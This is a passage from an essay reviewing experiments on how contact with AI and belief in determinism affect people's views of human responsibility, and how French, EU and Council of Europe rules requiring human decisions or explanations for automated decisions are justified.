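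### How all these results can hold

Suppose a woman spends an evening with a sympathetic chatbot. Afterwards, strangers seem a little colder to her. She is more convinced that love and morality make someone human, and less convinced that planning does. She is certain that she has feelings but no longer sure that only humans have them, and she feels closer to the immigrant family next door. Each of these changes matches a result from one of the experiments. They are compatible, though they may look contradictory, because "how people see human beings" covers several different questions.

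Two of the changes could make each other worse. If reading about AI leads people to see feeling as more essential to being human, and a warm robot lowers their estimate of how much others feel, then strangers will seem to have less of the quality that people now consider most important. Researchers could test this simply by asking the same people how essential feeling is and how much of it strangers have.

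Kim and McGill's theory of assimilation and contrast helps to explain results after the fact but is less useful for predicting them. It implies that people will see humans as more like machines when the machines seem moderately human, and as less like machines when the machines seem extreme. A current chatbot can seem moderately human because it consoles people as a friend would, and extreme because it does work in seconds that would take a friend days. The theory doesn't specify which impression will determine how people see humans.

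How an AI is presented may determine, in some cases, whether contact with it changes how people see human beings. Chen, Kim and colleagues (2025) found that describing a language model as a companion changes what kind of mind people think it has (*Presenting Large Language Models as Companions Affects What Mental Capacities People Attribute*). Pauketat, Shank and colleagues (2025) separate two ideas that stories about AI tend to mix, that a machine can govern itself and that it can feel (*Mental Models of Autonomy and Sentience Shape Reactions to AI*). Both papers are mainly about how people see machines, which is only the first half of the route that Kim and McGill propose, but they suggest that companies have some control over that half. For example, a company could sell a county the same software as a plain form-checker or as a caring assistant with a name.

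None of this evidence tests the worry's second link. Kim and McGill's questions about shakes and wristbands concern how employers treat workers, and Jackson and colleagues' questions about immigrants concern relations between human groups. Neither team asked whether people want a human being to decide their case, or whether they would vote for a law that requires one. Researchers could add Dong and colleagues' question about benefits claims to a survey in one line. If people who had just met a warm robot then cared less about having a human decide, that would be the first experimental evidence connecting the two links.

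### Three weeks with a chatbot

*A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use* (Guingrich and Graziano, 2025) followed people for much longer. The researchers randomly assigned 183 adults to spend at least ten minutes a day for 21 days either chatting with Replika, a companion chatbot, or playing word games such as Wordle. Participants sent in screenshots as proof, and 155 completed the study.

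The chatbot had no significant effect on people's loneliness, their social health (for example, whether they felt they belonged in their community) or how much they thought the daily task had affected their relationships. The Replika users reported a stronger wish for company and support after one and two weeks, but the difference was gone after three.

People who saw Replika as more humanlike were more likely to say that it had helped their relationships with friends and family. The correlation was strong (0.71 on the last day). If warm machines steadily reduced people's regard for one another, these users should have been the most affected. But people can be wrong about what is good for them, the broader questionnaire on social health showed no such connection, and the study did not ask the friends and families.

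The study also has limits as a test of Kim and McGill's idea. It measured people's relationships rather than how much humanity they saw in strangers, and someone can stay close to her sister while becoming colder towards call-centre staff. With about 77 people in each group, it had a good chance of detecting only differences of around 0.45 standard deviations or more, while most of Kim and McGill's effects on how people viewed and treated others were between 0.2 and 0.4. The exposure was also short. Participants chatted for ten minutes a day for three weeks, or about three and a half hours in total, which many people now spend with a chatbot in a few days.

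A project at the Oxford Internet Institute is testing more directly whether prolonged use of language models changes how people perceive others, using a longitudinal randomised trial. Such a trial would cover months at most, whereas the worry is that attitudes might change over a generation. To detect a change that slow, researchers would need to ask the same people the same questions every few years and compare heavy users with light ones. They would also have to allow for the possibility that people who already see others as mechanical are more drawn to chatbots.

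### Philosophical vertigo

Contact with AI might leave people unsure what a human being is, without making them see humans as more or less like machines. In *Philosophical vertigo with artificial intelligence*, Pollak, Morrin and Shanahan (2026) use the term "philosophical vertigo" for a loosening of the ordinary criteria by which people make sense of the world. It has three components. People rapidly revise their ideas about what kinds of beings exist, they stop agreeing on whom or what to believe, and everything starts to feel urgent and full of meaning.

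Pollak and colleagues describe two ways contact with AI could change how people see human beings. The first is through public exposure, which reaches even a family that never uses a chatbot. They still see advertisements for AI companions and warnings about faked voices, and hear arguments about whether machines are conscious. The second is through long private conversations with a chatbot, which gradually change how someone decides what to believe. Each could strengthen the other. For example, a person who has heard serious people discuss conscious machines may more readily treat her own chatbot as an authority. Public exposure would be a problem for the experiments, because people in the comparison groups have seen the same headlines.

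Pollak and colleagues treat reported cases of delusions involving AI, some of which ended in suicide or killing, as an early warning of milder changes in the wider population. The cases are real, but they can't show that the milder changes exist, because a few people react very badly to many things that leave most people unaffected. The paper presents no new data. Its most testable idea, which it labels a hypothesis, is that younger people will attribute minds to AI more often, and that older people who change their view will find the change more unsettling.

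Vertigo would fit the mixed experimental results fairly well. If people no longer have a firm idea of what a human being is, a dancing robot or a single article could easily shift their view in either direction. But people's answers also change easily on subjects they have never considered, and few have ever had to say how essential planning is to being human. The hypothesis is also hard to refute, because Pollak and colleagues suggest that a flood of confident opinions about AI may itself be a symptom. If doubt and certainty both count as signs of vertigo, a survey of opinions can't detect it. A better test would be to ask the same people the same questions several times a year. If AI is loosening their idea of a human being, their answers should become less consistent from one survey to the next, especially among those who use AI or read about it most.

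## Does a mechanical view of people weaken responsibility, and is it a mistake?

Someone who thinks of people as machines may stop seeing them as responsible for what they do. A caseworker who wrongly turned a family away might blame her upbringing and brain chemistry rather than herself, and the family might see no point in asking her to explain. If many people reasoned like this, the second link would hold, because they would care less about having a person answer for decisions. Psychologists have come close to testing this idea by telling people that free will is an illusion and then giving them a chance to cheat.

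### Cheating after reading about free will

In *The Value of Believing in Free Will*, Vohs and Schooler (2008) gave 30 undergraduates one of two passages by Francis Crick. One said that free will is an illusion, and the other was about consciousness. Each student then did 20 sums on a computer. The experimenter said that a fault would make each answer appear unless the student pressed the space bar, and asked the students to work honestly. Those who had read that free will is an illusion let the answer appear on 14 of the 20 sums on average, compared with just under 10 for the rest.

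In this experiment, doing nothing counted as cheating, so the passage may have made students passive rather than dishonest. Vohs and Schooler therefore designed a second experiment in which cheating took some effort. Students spent a minute on each of 15 statements, and one group's statements were deterministic, including "Ultimately, we are biological computers". They then marked their own tests, shredded the answer sheets and paid themselves a dollar for each correct answer. Those who had read the deterministic statements took more money than the others. But the researchers knew only the total taken by each group of two to five students, so one or two cheats could have raised a whole group's average.

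The result became famous, but other researchers had trouble repeating it. *Does encouraging a belief in determinism increase cheating?* (Nadelhoffer, Shepard and colleagues, 2020) reports five attempts with between 162 and 982 participants. In the first three, the material did not reduce belief in free will. In the largest, it reduced belief by about 0.15 standard deviations but did not increase cheating. People who read the deterministic statements claimed 9.88 correct answers out of 15, slightly fewer than the comparison group's 10.11. The test differed from the original in that participants worked online and competed for ten $10 bonuses instead of earning a dollar per answer, so they had less to gain by lying.

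*Manipulating Belief in Free Will and Its Downstream Consequences* (Genschow, Cracco and colleagues, 2022) combined 145 experiments, 95 of them unpublished. On average, the material participants read lowered their belief in free will by 0.29 standard deviations. It also weakened their belief that the mind is separate from the body, which is closer to the worry that people will see themselves as machines. But the effect on belief was smaller when researchers measured it at the end of a session rather than straight after the reading.

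For cheating, the average effect across eight experiments was 0.39 standard deviations, with a margin of error that included zero. The larger effects came mostly from the smaller studies. A small study can reach statistical significance only if its result is large, so if researchers tend to publish significant results, small published studies will overestimate the effect. To correct for this, Genschow and colleagues used the relation between the studies' precision and their results, and estimated that a study with almost no random error would find no effect. They warn that this correction is unreliable with so few experiments. Their other checks found no clear evidence for or against an effect on behaviour.

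Reading a text against free will may not even change people's beliefs as much as it seems to. In *Does reading an anti-free will text affect beliefs related to free will*, Genschow, Protzko and Braem (2026) tested whether the change lasts. Their paper is a registered report, so the journal reviewed the plan before the researchers had results. In two experiments, people who had read a short text against free will still reported weaker belief in it the next day, and in one of the two they also did so a week later. In a third experiment, the researchers made sure that participants did not connect the later questions with the earlier reading, and the effect disappeared. Participants in the first two experiments may have remembered the text and given the answers they thought the researchers wanted.

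Elizabeth Seto, a psychologist who studies these beliefs, thinks the method is at fault. In *Belief in Free Will* (Seto, 2026), she argues that abstract statements don't engage people, and describes an alternative she developed with a colleague. Participants choose three statements about free will and explain, from their own experience, why each is true or why each is false. Those who argued against free will felt more alienated from themselves and thought it less feasible to move up in society. These results may not depend on a belief about free will, because writing about times when they had no choice is likely to make people feel less in control of their lives, whatever they believe.

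Seto also discusses experiments by other researchers in which people who read arguments against free will conformed more to others, but the combined effect on conformity in Genschow and colleagues' meta-analysis was also indistinguishable from zero. A reliable effect would matter more for human control than petty cheating does, because a caseworker who trusts her own judgement less may defer to software sooner.

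This is fairly good evidence that reading a short text does not make people dishonest. It is much weaker evidence about the effects of a view that people absorb over years, because none of these experiments has produced a lasting change of belief whose consequences researchers could measure. Vohs and Schooler themselves warned against reading too much into modest forms of cheating.

### Less appetite for punishment

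A mechanical view could also make people more merciful, as La Mettrie hoped it would make judges. Shariff, Greene and colleagues (2014), in *Free Will and Punishment*, distinguish retribution, which gives offenders the suffering they deserve, from punishment that aims at a benefit such as deterrence. Among 244 Americans, those who believed more strongly in free will thought retribution more important, but their belief did not predict how much they supported punishment that benefits society.

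In the second study, 46 students imagined serving on the jury of a man who had beaten someone to death. They read that treatment would prevent him from offending again and that more time in prison would deter nobody else, which left retribution as the main reason to keep him there. Students who had read Crick's attack on free will recommended about five years in prison, and the others about ten.

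The third study is closer to how people usually encounter the mechanical view. Some of its 88 students read articles about brain imaging that never mentioned free will or responsibility. They blamed the offender less than students who read about nuclear power and headache remedies (5.48 out of 7 against 6.03), and recommended shorter sentences. Learning how brains work seems to have been enough to lower both the blame and the recommended punishment.

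Shariff and colleagues then followed students through a ten-week neuroscience course. The average sentence they recommended fell from 3.41 to 2.91 on a seven-point scale. But it also fell in a geography course, from 3.32 to 3.08, and the difference between the two declines could easily be due to chance. Students who felt they had learned more about the brain became more lenient, although their grades did not predict the change.

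The evidence that a mechanical view of people makes us punish less is no stronger than the evidence that it makes us cheat more. Across nine experiments, Genschow and colleagues found a small reduction in punishment that they could not distinguish from zero. Vohs and Schooler, who ran the cheating study, also worked on the 2014 punishment paper, which used some of the same material. A reader who favors shorter prison sentences therefore has no good reason to believe the punishment results while dismissing the ones about cheating.

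If the effect is real, it need not damage accountability. A family that has wrongly lost its food aid needs someone to explain the decision and restore the money, and neither requires the caseworker to suffer. But Shariff and colleagues point out that outrage motivates people to impose punishments that are burdensome but necessary. Suing a state agency takes years, and people who see a wrongful accusation as a misfortune that no one is to blame for may not bother.

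### Feeling less human after doing wrong

People can also apply a low view of human beings to themselves. The Association for Psychological Science's *How Self-Dehumanization Spirals Into Unethical Behavior* summarises eight studies by Maryam Kouchaki and colleagues. In the first, 156 people wrote about something ethical they had done, something unethical, or how they spent their evenings. Those who described doing wrong then rated themselves lower on how far they acted on purpose and how capable they were of emotion. In another study, people who imagined failing an exam without cheating did not rate themselves lower, so the drop was probably not just a response to a bad experience.

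Three further studies tested whether this self-image leads to more wrongdoing. People in the group meant to feel less human were more likely to misreport a coin toss for money and to give a partner the harder of two tasks. But according to the Association's description, the researchers produced the feeling with the same kind of writing exercise. Someone who has just recalled behaving badly may cheat for other reasons, such as no longer seeing herself as honest.

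In the last study, 293 students could take a $2 reward that they knew they hadn't earned, and 134 did. Those who took it rated themselves as less human and cheated more on a later test. But the students chose whether to take the money, so those who did may have been less honest from the start.

In the best-supported part of this research, wrongdoing comes first and the lower self-image follows, the reverse of the order the worry assumes. Kyle Dobson, one of the researchers, suggests that denying our capacity to plan and control ourselves could reduce the responsibility we feel. A caseworker who has treated a family badly may find comfort in calling herself a cog, which would make the machine language an excuse for what she did. That excuse could still do harm by making the next bad decision easier.

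These studies also measured how capable of intention and emotion people think they are. Someone can believe that her brain is a physical mechanism and still rate herself highly on both.

### Sharing the blame with a machine

Software lets people make another excuse, that the machine did it. Dong and Bocian (2023), in *Responsibility gaps and self-interest bias*, asked 391 Americans to imagine that a Tesla hit a pedestrian after its owner had chosen an "Assertive" driving style. Some participants imagined that they owned the car, and others that someone called Alex did. On a scale from -50 to 50, the first group rated their own part at -32.6, and the second rated Alex's at -36.0. The first group also credited the car with somewhat more awareness and control.

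The second study concerned Delphi, an AI system that gives moral verdicts. About half of the study's 587 participants imagined that they or another person had kept $8 out of $10 and given a stranger $2. When Delphi had called this split ethical, people rated themselves less harshly (-11.6) than the other person (-20.8). When Delphi had called it unethical, they rated themselves more harshly (-18.2) than the other person (-12.9). So people used Delphi's approval as an excuse for their own selfishness, but its disapproval seems to have made that selfishness harder to justify.

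Nobody in these studies had hurt a pedestrian or kept any money, and people may excuse themselves more when they have something to lose. But the excuse did not depend on a low view of human beings, since people in the driving study raised their opinion of the car instead of lowering their opinion of themselves.

Newer experiments appear to contradict this. Nyilasy, Bastian and colleagues (2026), in *AI-Induced Human Responsibility (AIHR) in AI-human teams*, told people about two-member teams that processed bank loans. An audit had found the team at fault, but nothing indicated which member had made the mistake. In one study, 601 people divided responsibility between the two members on a scale from 0 to 100. The first member was either the participant or a person called Jo, and the second was either a human colleague or an AI system. The table gives the first member's average share.

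| First member of the team | Human partner | AI partner |
|---|---|---|
| The participant | 45.3 | 55.6 |
| Jo | 55.1 | 64.1 |

Across four studies with 1,801 participants, working with AI raised the human's share of responsibility by about ten points (ranging from 7 to 14), even when people were judging themselves. In the study that tested for a reason, people saw the human as freer to act than the AI, which accounted for a little under half of the increase. One study also measured how much of a mind people saw in the AI, but this did not help explain the result.

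The two papers are compatible because they make different comparisons. Dong and Bocian compared how people judge themselves and others when AI is involved. Nyilasy and colleagues compared people who work with AI to people who work with a colleague. The table shows both effects. Participants gave themselves less responsibility than they gave Jo whether their partner was a human or an AI, by about 10 points with a human and about 8 with an AI. So in this study, people were no more self-serving when they could blame a machine than when they could blame a colleague.

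Nyilasy and colleagues did not register their plans in advance. They studied only bank lending and measured only what people said. Their scale also forced participants to divide a fixed amount of responsibility, whereas in real organisations a manager who gives a task to a competent assistant remains answerable for it, and the assistant becomes answerable as well.

Even so, these results count against the claim that people who work with machines stop wanting a human to answer for decisions. Participants looked for someone to hold responsible even when they had no evidence that the person was at fault. This could be unfair to that person, which is why Nyilasy and colleagues warn of scapegoating. Michigan's officials say that the eligibility specialist remains responsible for every food-aid decision, but a specialist who can't tell why the software flagged a case can't explain the result to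 the family or correct it.

### If people really are mechanisms

A harmful belief can still be true. The blog post *Does eroding belief in free will cause cheating?* (Why Evolution Is True, 2013) points out that creationists object to evolution the same way others object to denials of free will, by warning that the idea is bad for society. That warning is not evidence against evolution. Many scientists and philosophers think human beings are extremely complicated physical mechanisms and nothing more. If they are right, someone who comes to see herself that way has learned something, and critics who want to prevent this are asking her to believe a comforting falsehood.

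The philosopher Saul Smilansky has defended something like that falsehood, because he thinks a general loss of belief in free will would be catastrophic. But accountability would then last only as long as most people did not find out what the philosophers knew, and a government that relied on it would have a reason to discourage the study of the brain.

Compatibilists think that nobody has to choose between truth and responsibility. They hold that a person can be free and responsible even if physical causes produce everything she does. Daniel Dennett, who defended this view in *Elbow Room* (1984) and *Freedom Evolves* (2003), argued roughly as follows:

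1. When we ask whether someone is responsible, we want to know whether she could notice reasons, weigh them and act on them.
2. These are abilities, and a thing has them because of how its parts work together.
3. A physical mechanism can have parts that work together in that way, and most adults do.
4. So someone can be a mechanism and also be responsible.

Dennett liked to use chess programs as an example. Two programs can run on the same computer, which follows its instructions exactly, yet one may be far better at detecting threats and avoiding them. This difference is real and useful to know about, even though both programs are subject to the laws of physics. Similarly, a caseworker who ignored a payslip in the file differs from one whom the software had locked out of the file. Physical causes produced both caseworkers' actions, but only the first had a chance to make the right decision.

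Many philosophers doubt that we can be responsible for our actions if they are determined. Peter van Inwagen argued that if the past and the laws of nature fix everything we do, and we control neither, then we don't control what we do. Derk Pereboom imagined neuroscientists who secretly arrange a man's brain so that he reasons selfishly and kills for his own advantage. The man notices reasons, weighs them and acts on them, but many people hesitate to blame him. Pereboom asks why an ordinary murderer is any different if his genes and upbringing produced the same selfish reasoning. Some compatibilists reply that the manipulated man is responsible. Others say that manipulation bypasses his abilities in a way that upbringing does not.

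People can hold each other accountable without agreeing about free will. Pereboom denies that anyone deserves to suffer for what they did, but he accepts that we can ask wrongdoers to explain themselves, make amends and change. Those practices meet most of the requirements in Bovens's definition of accountability. A county could therefore employ a director who believes in the soul, a compatibilist supervisor and a caseworker who thinks free will is an illusion, and still expect all three to give reasons for a denial and correct it if they were wrong.

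Ordinary people may already be closer to compatibilism than early experimenters assumed. In Nadelhoffer and colleagues' first study, people who read the deterministic statements agreed more that science can explain behaviour through causes such as genes, averaging 3.14 on a five-point scale compared with 2.77 in the other group. Their belief in free will did not fall. This puzzled the researchers, but it is consistent with compatibilism, which holds that such explanations give no reason to stop believing in free will. One modest study can't show that most people think this way, but Genschow and colleagues also cite research suggesting that compatibilist views are more common among the public than philosophers and psychologists had assumed.

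### Responsibility without a theory

P. F. Strawson, an Oxford philosopher, argued in the 1962 lecture "Freedom and Resentment" that holding people responsible never depended on metaphysics. We resent someone who treads on our hand out of spite, feel grateful to someone who helps us on purpose, and forgive people who apologise. Strawson called these responses "reactive attitudes". We drop them for particular reasons, for example because the person slipped, didn't know, or is a small child. Discovering that all behaviour has causes wouldn't give us a reason of that kind, because it wouldn't show that everybody slipped or is a child.

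Strawson also doubted that people could give these attitudes up, because friendship, love and quarrelling consist largely of them. If people could choose, he thought they should consider what human life would gain or lose, which they can't learn from a theory of causation. He would have predicted the weak experimental results, because if responsibility rests on how people live together, reading a page of Crick should hardly affect it. But the results don't confirm his explanation, since reading one page of any text may be too little to change a habit.

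Strawson's argument is less reassuring about institutions than about personal relationships. He described a second way of seeing people, the objective attitude, in which we treat someone as a thing to manage, cure or train. We take it towards people who are seriously ill, and sometimes towards anyone, as a relief from "the strains of involvement". Nobody could live with their family entirely that way, but an institution can easily treat thousands of claimants that way while its staff still feel ordinary love and resentment at home.

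A heavy caseload and a habit of seeing each family as a risk score could be enough to make staff at a benefits office stop thinking of claimants as people who deserve reasons for decisions, even if no one there has adopted a theory of the mind. This danger exists whether or not physicalism, the view that people are wholly physical, is true.

### What doesn't follow from being a machine

Critics of machine language can use this point. Vallor, for example, can accept a physical account of the brain and still object to people who measure human beings by their success at tasks. On this view, the harm comes from describing people in terms such as output and efficiency, which capture very little about them. The point is less useful to Leo, because he bases human dignity on a relation to God that physicalists reject. But even physicalists can share his objection to the technocratic paradigm.

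The passage from a physical view of people to a thin one can seem natural, and it helps to write it out:

1. Human beings are machines.
2. We may judge machines by their output alone and scrap them when better ones come along.
3. So we may do the same to human beings.

The argument fails because "machine" changes its meaning. In the first claim it means any physical system that works by cause and effect, and in the second it means the devices people have mostly owned so far, such as forklifts and dishwashers. We may scrap a dishwasher because, as far as anyone can tell, nothing matters to it. It has no plans and feels no pain, and nobody has made it a promise. This has nothing to do with its being physical, since a baby and a stone are both made of atoms and no one concludes that we may treat them alike.

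If human beings are machines in the broad sense, then some machines grieve, keep promises and mind how others treat them, so the second claim is false as a general rule. A consistent physicalist can also argue that if a physical mechanism can have rights, being a mechanism is no reason to deny rights to something else. Whether any AI system has experiences that would matter in this way is a separate question, and neither answer would lower a caseworker's standing.

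Thin categories also fail by the physicalist's own standards. A report might describe a caseworker as a processor of 40 files a day with an error rate of 6%. Both figures may be correct, but a complete physical account of her would include whatever in her brain lets her recognise that a claimant is too upset to read a form, and whatever makes her ashamed of having been rude to him. The report leaves these out because nobody asked for them. Someone who cares about the truth should object to treating the report as a full description, as Weizenbaum did when scientists mistook their own simplifications for complete accounts.

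An argument can be bad and still persuade people. A tired manager may go from "brains are computers" to "staff are equipment" without noticing that the second claim needs separate support, and hearing machine words every day could make this mistake easier. The experiments on free will can't show whether this happens, because they tested how people act after reading that causes determine their behaviour, not after hearing colleagues described as throughput. Kim and McGill's experiments are somewhat more relevant, because they measured whether people seem cold and interchangeable.

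Separating the two ideas does create a problem for the critics. If the harm comes from judging people by output alone, a survey that asks whether the mind is a machine will miss much of it. A manager who believes that every employee has an immortal soul may still dismiss the slowest five each year, and a neuroscientist who thinks that her patients are entirely mechanical may sit all night with one who is dying.

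## Which rules that hold AI to account depend on a view of the person?

Some laws require a person to make, review or be able to overturn automated decisions, and they bind even a manager who judges staff by output alone. The worry is that these laws, among other institutions, will decay if people come to see themselves as machines. Whether that change could weaken such a law depends partly on why legislators passed it. Some of these laws exist because software makes mistakes that people can catch. Others rest on human dignity, the idea that each person has a worth that others must respect whatever she produces or costs, and that deciding her fate by formula treats her as a thing. People who saw themselves as machines might stop caring about dignity, but they would still want someone to correct mistakes.

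### Profiles in French courts

In 1974 the newspaper Le Monde revealed a French government plan, called SAFARI, to link official files on every citizen through a single identifying number. The outcry led to a data protection law in January 1978. Article 1, in the text the Sénat adopted, required computing to serve each citizen and not to harm "human identity", human rights, privacy or liberty. When a decision involved judging human behaviour, Article 2 barred courts from basing it on an automated profile of the person. Government offices and companies could use such a profile, but not as the only basis for a decision.

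The stricter rule for courts is a clue that legislators were worried about more than error. If error had been their only concern, they could have let judges weigh a profile alongside other evidence, roughly as American courts do. In *State v. Loomis* (2016), the Wisconsin Supreme Court allowed judges to consider a risk score from a program called COMPAS when sentencing, as long as the score did not determine the sentence. The French ban applies however accurate the profile is, which suggests legislators believed a court should judge what someone did rather than rely on a computer's assessment of her character. But the law never states that belief, and Article 3, which lets people learn and contest the information and reasoning a computer has used against them, serves accuracy as well as dignity.

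The deputy Paula Forteza restated the court ban when France revised the law (Forteza (2018), in *Amendement n° CL104*), and it is now Article 47. That same year, legislators loosened the rule for government offices. An agency may now let software alone decide many individual cases if it can explain to the person concerned how the software reached the result, but an official must still decide any appeal to the agency. France's Constitutional Council added that an agency may not rely solely on an algorithm that revises its own rules without the agency's control, because nobody could then explain how it reached the result. France therefore no longer requires a person to take part in every administrative decision, but someone must still be able to account for it.

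A ministerial reply of December 2019, discussed in *Place des algorithmes dans le secteur juridique* (2022), mixes the two reasons. It objects that a program tested on European rulings got 20% of its answers wrong, too many for a tool meant to help people decide. It then calls Article 47 the main guarantee against entirely algorithmic justice. If the error rate fell to 2%, the objection would be much weaker, but Article 47's ban would still apply.

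### Article 22 and the credit score

The European Commission took up the French idea in 1990, in its first draft of a European data protection law. It wanted people to be able to take part in decisions that matter to them, which they couldn't do if institutions decided solely on the basis of a "data shadow". In a 1992 draft it added that software's results look objective, so an official may give them too much weight and abandon his own responsibility. Leo XIV makes much the same complaint in his encyclical. Both reasons apply even when the software is right, since a person judged on a perfectly accurate data shadow still has no part in the decision.

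The present rule is Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which has applied across the EU since 2018. It gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if the decision has legal or similarly serious effects. There are exceptions for decisions that a contract requires, that a law authorises with safeguards, or to which the person has explicitly consented. When a firm relies on a contract or on consent, the person can still demand human intervention, give her side and contest the result. Under a recital, one of the explanatory paragraphs that precede the binding text, firms should also minimise errors and prevent discrimination. Article 22 is therefore justified both as a way to give people a say in these decisions and as a protection against error and discrimination. Neither the article nor that recital mentions dignity.

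A case about SCHUFA, Germany's main credit agency, required the EU's Court of Justice to decide who makes an automated decision. A lender had refused a woman a loan after SCHUFA gave her a poor score. She asked how SCHUFA had calculated it, and the agency described its method in general terms but withheld the details as a trade secret. It argued that it only supplied the score and the lender made the decision. In December 2023 the Court ruled that calculating the score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. Otherwise the woman couldn't have got a proper explanation from either company, because the lender didn't know how the score worked and SCHUFA denied making the decision.

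That reasoning concerns a gap in accountability, so it would hold even if SCHUFA's scores were never wrong, though the Court also cited the risks of error and discrimination. The Court also read Article 22 as a prohibition, which binds firms whether or not anyone complains. The ruling could apply to a benefits office whose caseworkers nearly always follow the software, but the Court left national judges to decide how heavily someone must rely on a score before the rule applies. In February 2025, the Court strengthened the right to an explanation in a case about an Austrian woman who was refused a mobile phone contract costing €10 a month. Companies must describe the procedure and principles they actually applied to a person's data clearly enough for that person to contest the result.

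In November 2025 the Commission proposed rewording Article 22 in the "Digital Omnibus", a package of changes to EU digital law. The new wording would list the conditions under which firms may automate decisions, and would let them automate a decision for a contract even when a person could have made it. EDRi (2026), a network of digital rights groups, objected that this moves away from a prohibition with limited exceptions. Member states seem to have had doubts too, since EDRi's *The Digital Omnibus* reports that a draft of their first compromise text left the change out.

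The member states agreed on their negotiating position on 21 October 2026, according to the Council of the EU's *Digital rulebook* (2026). They must now negotiate with the European Parliament, as White explains in *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus*. Article 22 therefore still has its old wording as of December 2026, though the change could return during the talks. The package is officially meant to simplify the rules. Lawmakers can loosen a human-oversight rule to save firms trouble, without anyone arguing that people no longer deserve a human decision.

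### The AI Act and a treaty about dignity

The EU's AI Act (2024) comes closer to treating human oversight as a safety measure. Under Article 14, companies must design high-risk AI systems so that people can oversee them. The overseer must be able to understand the system's limits, ignore or reverse its output, and stop it, and must stay alert to automation bias, the tendency to trust a machine too readily. The stated aim is to prevent or reduce risks to health, safety and fundamental rights. For some systems that identify people by their faces or other physical features, two people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it. This rule is plainly a check for errors, since a second confirmation does little for the suspect's dignity unless the match is wrong.

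The Act still refers to dignity, which EU law counts among the fundamental rights. One recital describes oversight as part of making AI a tool that respects dignity. Another accepts that AI may help judges but says the final decision must remain "a human-driven activity", without making this depend on how often judges are wrong.

Article 86 gives people a right to an explanation. Anyone seriously harmed by a decision made using a high-risk system can ask the organisation that used it what part the system played and what the main elements of the decision were. High-risk systems include software that decides who is eligible for public benefits, so a European family that lost its food aid through such a system could use this right. An explanation may expose a mistake, but the family could demand one even if the decision was correct.

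The Act's rules for high-risk systems were due to apply in August 2026. That June, EUbusiness' *Final green light for simpler, streamlined EU rules on artificial intelligence* (2026) reported final approval of a law postponing them. The rules will now apply from 2 December 2027 to sensitive uses such as benefits, and from 2 August 2028 to AI built into regulated products, according to the European Parliament's research briefing *AI Act* (2025, updated October 2026). SCL's *European Parliament and Council of the EU agree Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) lists education, employment and migration among the areas postponed to 2027.

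Article 14 is therefore not yet binding. The new timetable also covers the duty to tell people that a high-risk system was used in a decision about them, according to Digital Policy Alert's *European Parliament and Council of the EU reached provisional agreement*. This undermines Article 86 for now, because people who don't know that software was involved have no reason to ask about it, and because the right it grants depends on the same high-risk category.

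The official explanation for the delay is that the technical standards showing companies how to comply were late. The European standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025 and published the first standard only in October 2026. Raposo (2026), in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, thinks the Act demands too much of high-risk systems and complains that the EU has only given itself more time. Cost and unfinished standards have weakened an institution that protects human judgement. Fading values may have made the delay easier to accept, but these explanations provide no evidence of that.

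The law closest to the worry about self-image is a treaty on AI, which the Council of Europe (2024) opened for signature in September 2024. The Council of Europe is a human rights organisation of 46 states and is separate from the EU. Article 7 of the treaty requires countries to respect human dignity and individual autonomy. The Council of Europe's *Explanatory Report* (2024) adds that the use of AI should not dehumanise individuals or "reduce them to mere data points", and that people should not anthropomorphise AI in a way that interferes with human dignity. These warnings cover both things Kim and McGill tested, a higher view of machines and a lower view of people.

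Article 7 leaves each country to decide what respect for dignity requires. The convention's articles on remedies and safeguards are more practical, requiring that people have enough information to contest a decision that AI made or substantially shaped, and a way to complain. The Explanatory Report suggests human review before or after the decision, by people with the competence, training and authority to do it. *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence*, a legal analysis, argues that the convention's principles can guide how human rights standards develop, so the dignity clause could eventually matter in court.

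The treaty's dignity clause matters less for now because the treaty is not in force. It needs five ratifications, at least three of them from member states of the Council of Europe. Overheid.nl's *Kaderverdrag van de Raad van Europa over artificiële intelligentie* records that the EU ratified it on 15 May 2026, but the EU is not a member state, and the Council of Europe lists no other party. The EU has also declared that it will apply the treaty to private companies through the AI Act, so the dignity clause would apply to them through the rules that the EU has just postponed.

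### When software makes fewer mistakes

Suppose a benefits office decides 1,000 claims a month. Caseworkers would get 80 wrong and software would get 30 wrong. Requiring a human decision therefore adds 50 mistakes a month, and if accuracy is the only reason for the requirement, the office should drop it. Having a caseworker redo every case and overrule the software whenever she disagrees doesn't help, because her answer always prevails and the office again makes 80 mistakes.

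Accuracy can still justify human review on request. Suppose 100 people ask for a review, including all 30 whose cases the software got wrong. If the caseworker gets 8% of these 100 cases wrong, mistakes fall from 30 to 8. Disputed cases may be harder than average, but review still reduces mistakes as long as her error rate stays below 30%, the share of complaints that are justified.

Even this argument fails if the software improves enough. At an error rate of 0.3%, it would make the wrong decision for only three people in 1,000. If those three and the same 70 others complain, about 4% of the 73 complaints are justified, and a caseworker who errs 8% of the time will leave about six mistakes instead of three. Anyone who cares only about accuracy should therefore abolish the review.

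A person's claim to be judged by someone who can answer for the decision doesn't depend on any of these figures. Even a family that the office was right to refuse has reason to want an official who can explain the refusal, listen to an objection and change the result if the objection is good. The office could meet that claim while letting software make all the initial decisions. With the improved software, keeping the review would lead to about three extra mistakes a month, which someone would have to justify. The review may still be worth keeping, since those who complained would at least know who had decided and why.

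Acting on a stronger claim, that only a human being may judge another, would do much more harm. At the original error rates, the office would make 50 extra mistakes a month, some of which would leave families without food. People who defend this claim on grounds of dignity would have to explain what those families gain from it. They would also have to say whether a claimant may waive the protection. Article 22 allows this through its exception for consent, while the French ban on profiles in court does not.

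| Rule | Main reason | If software makes fewer mistakes than people |
|---|---|---|
| French ban on profiles in court | Human identity | The reason survives |
| GDPR, Article 22 | A say in the decision, and fewer errors | The right to contest survives better than the prohibition |
| AI Act, Article 14 | Preventing harm | The reason weakens, except where the harm is to dignity |
| AI Act, Article 86 | Being able to exercise one's rights | The reason survives |
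| Council of Europe convention, Article 7 | Dignity | The reason survives, but the duty is vague |

Rules justified by accuracy could weaken as AI improves, and a change in how people see themselves could weaken those justified by dignity. Rules based on the demand for someone who can answer for a decision seem safer than either. A woman who believes that her brain is a computer will still want to know why her food aid stopped and whom she can ask to restore it. She would give up that demand only if she stopped caring about reasons, which is a much bigger change than adopting a theory of the mind. Even a well-justified rule may fail in practice, though, for example if the official she reaches has no power to help.

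### Why people think human judges are fairer

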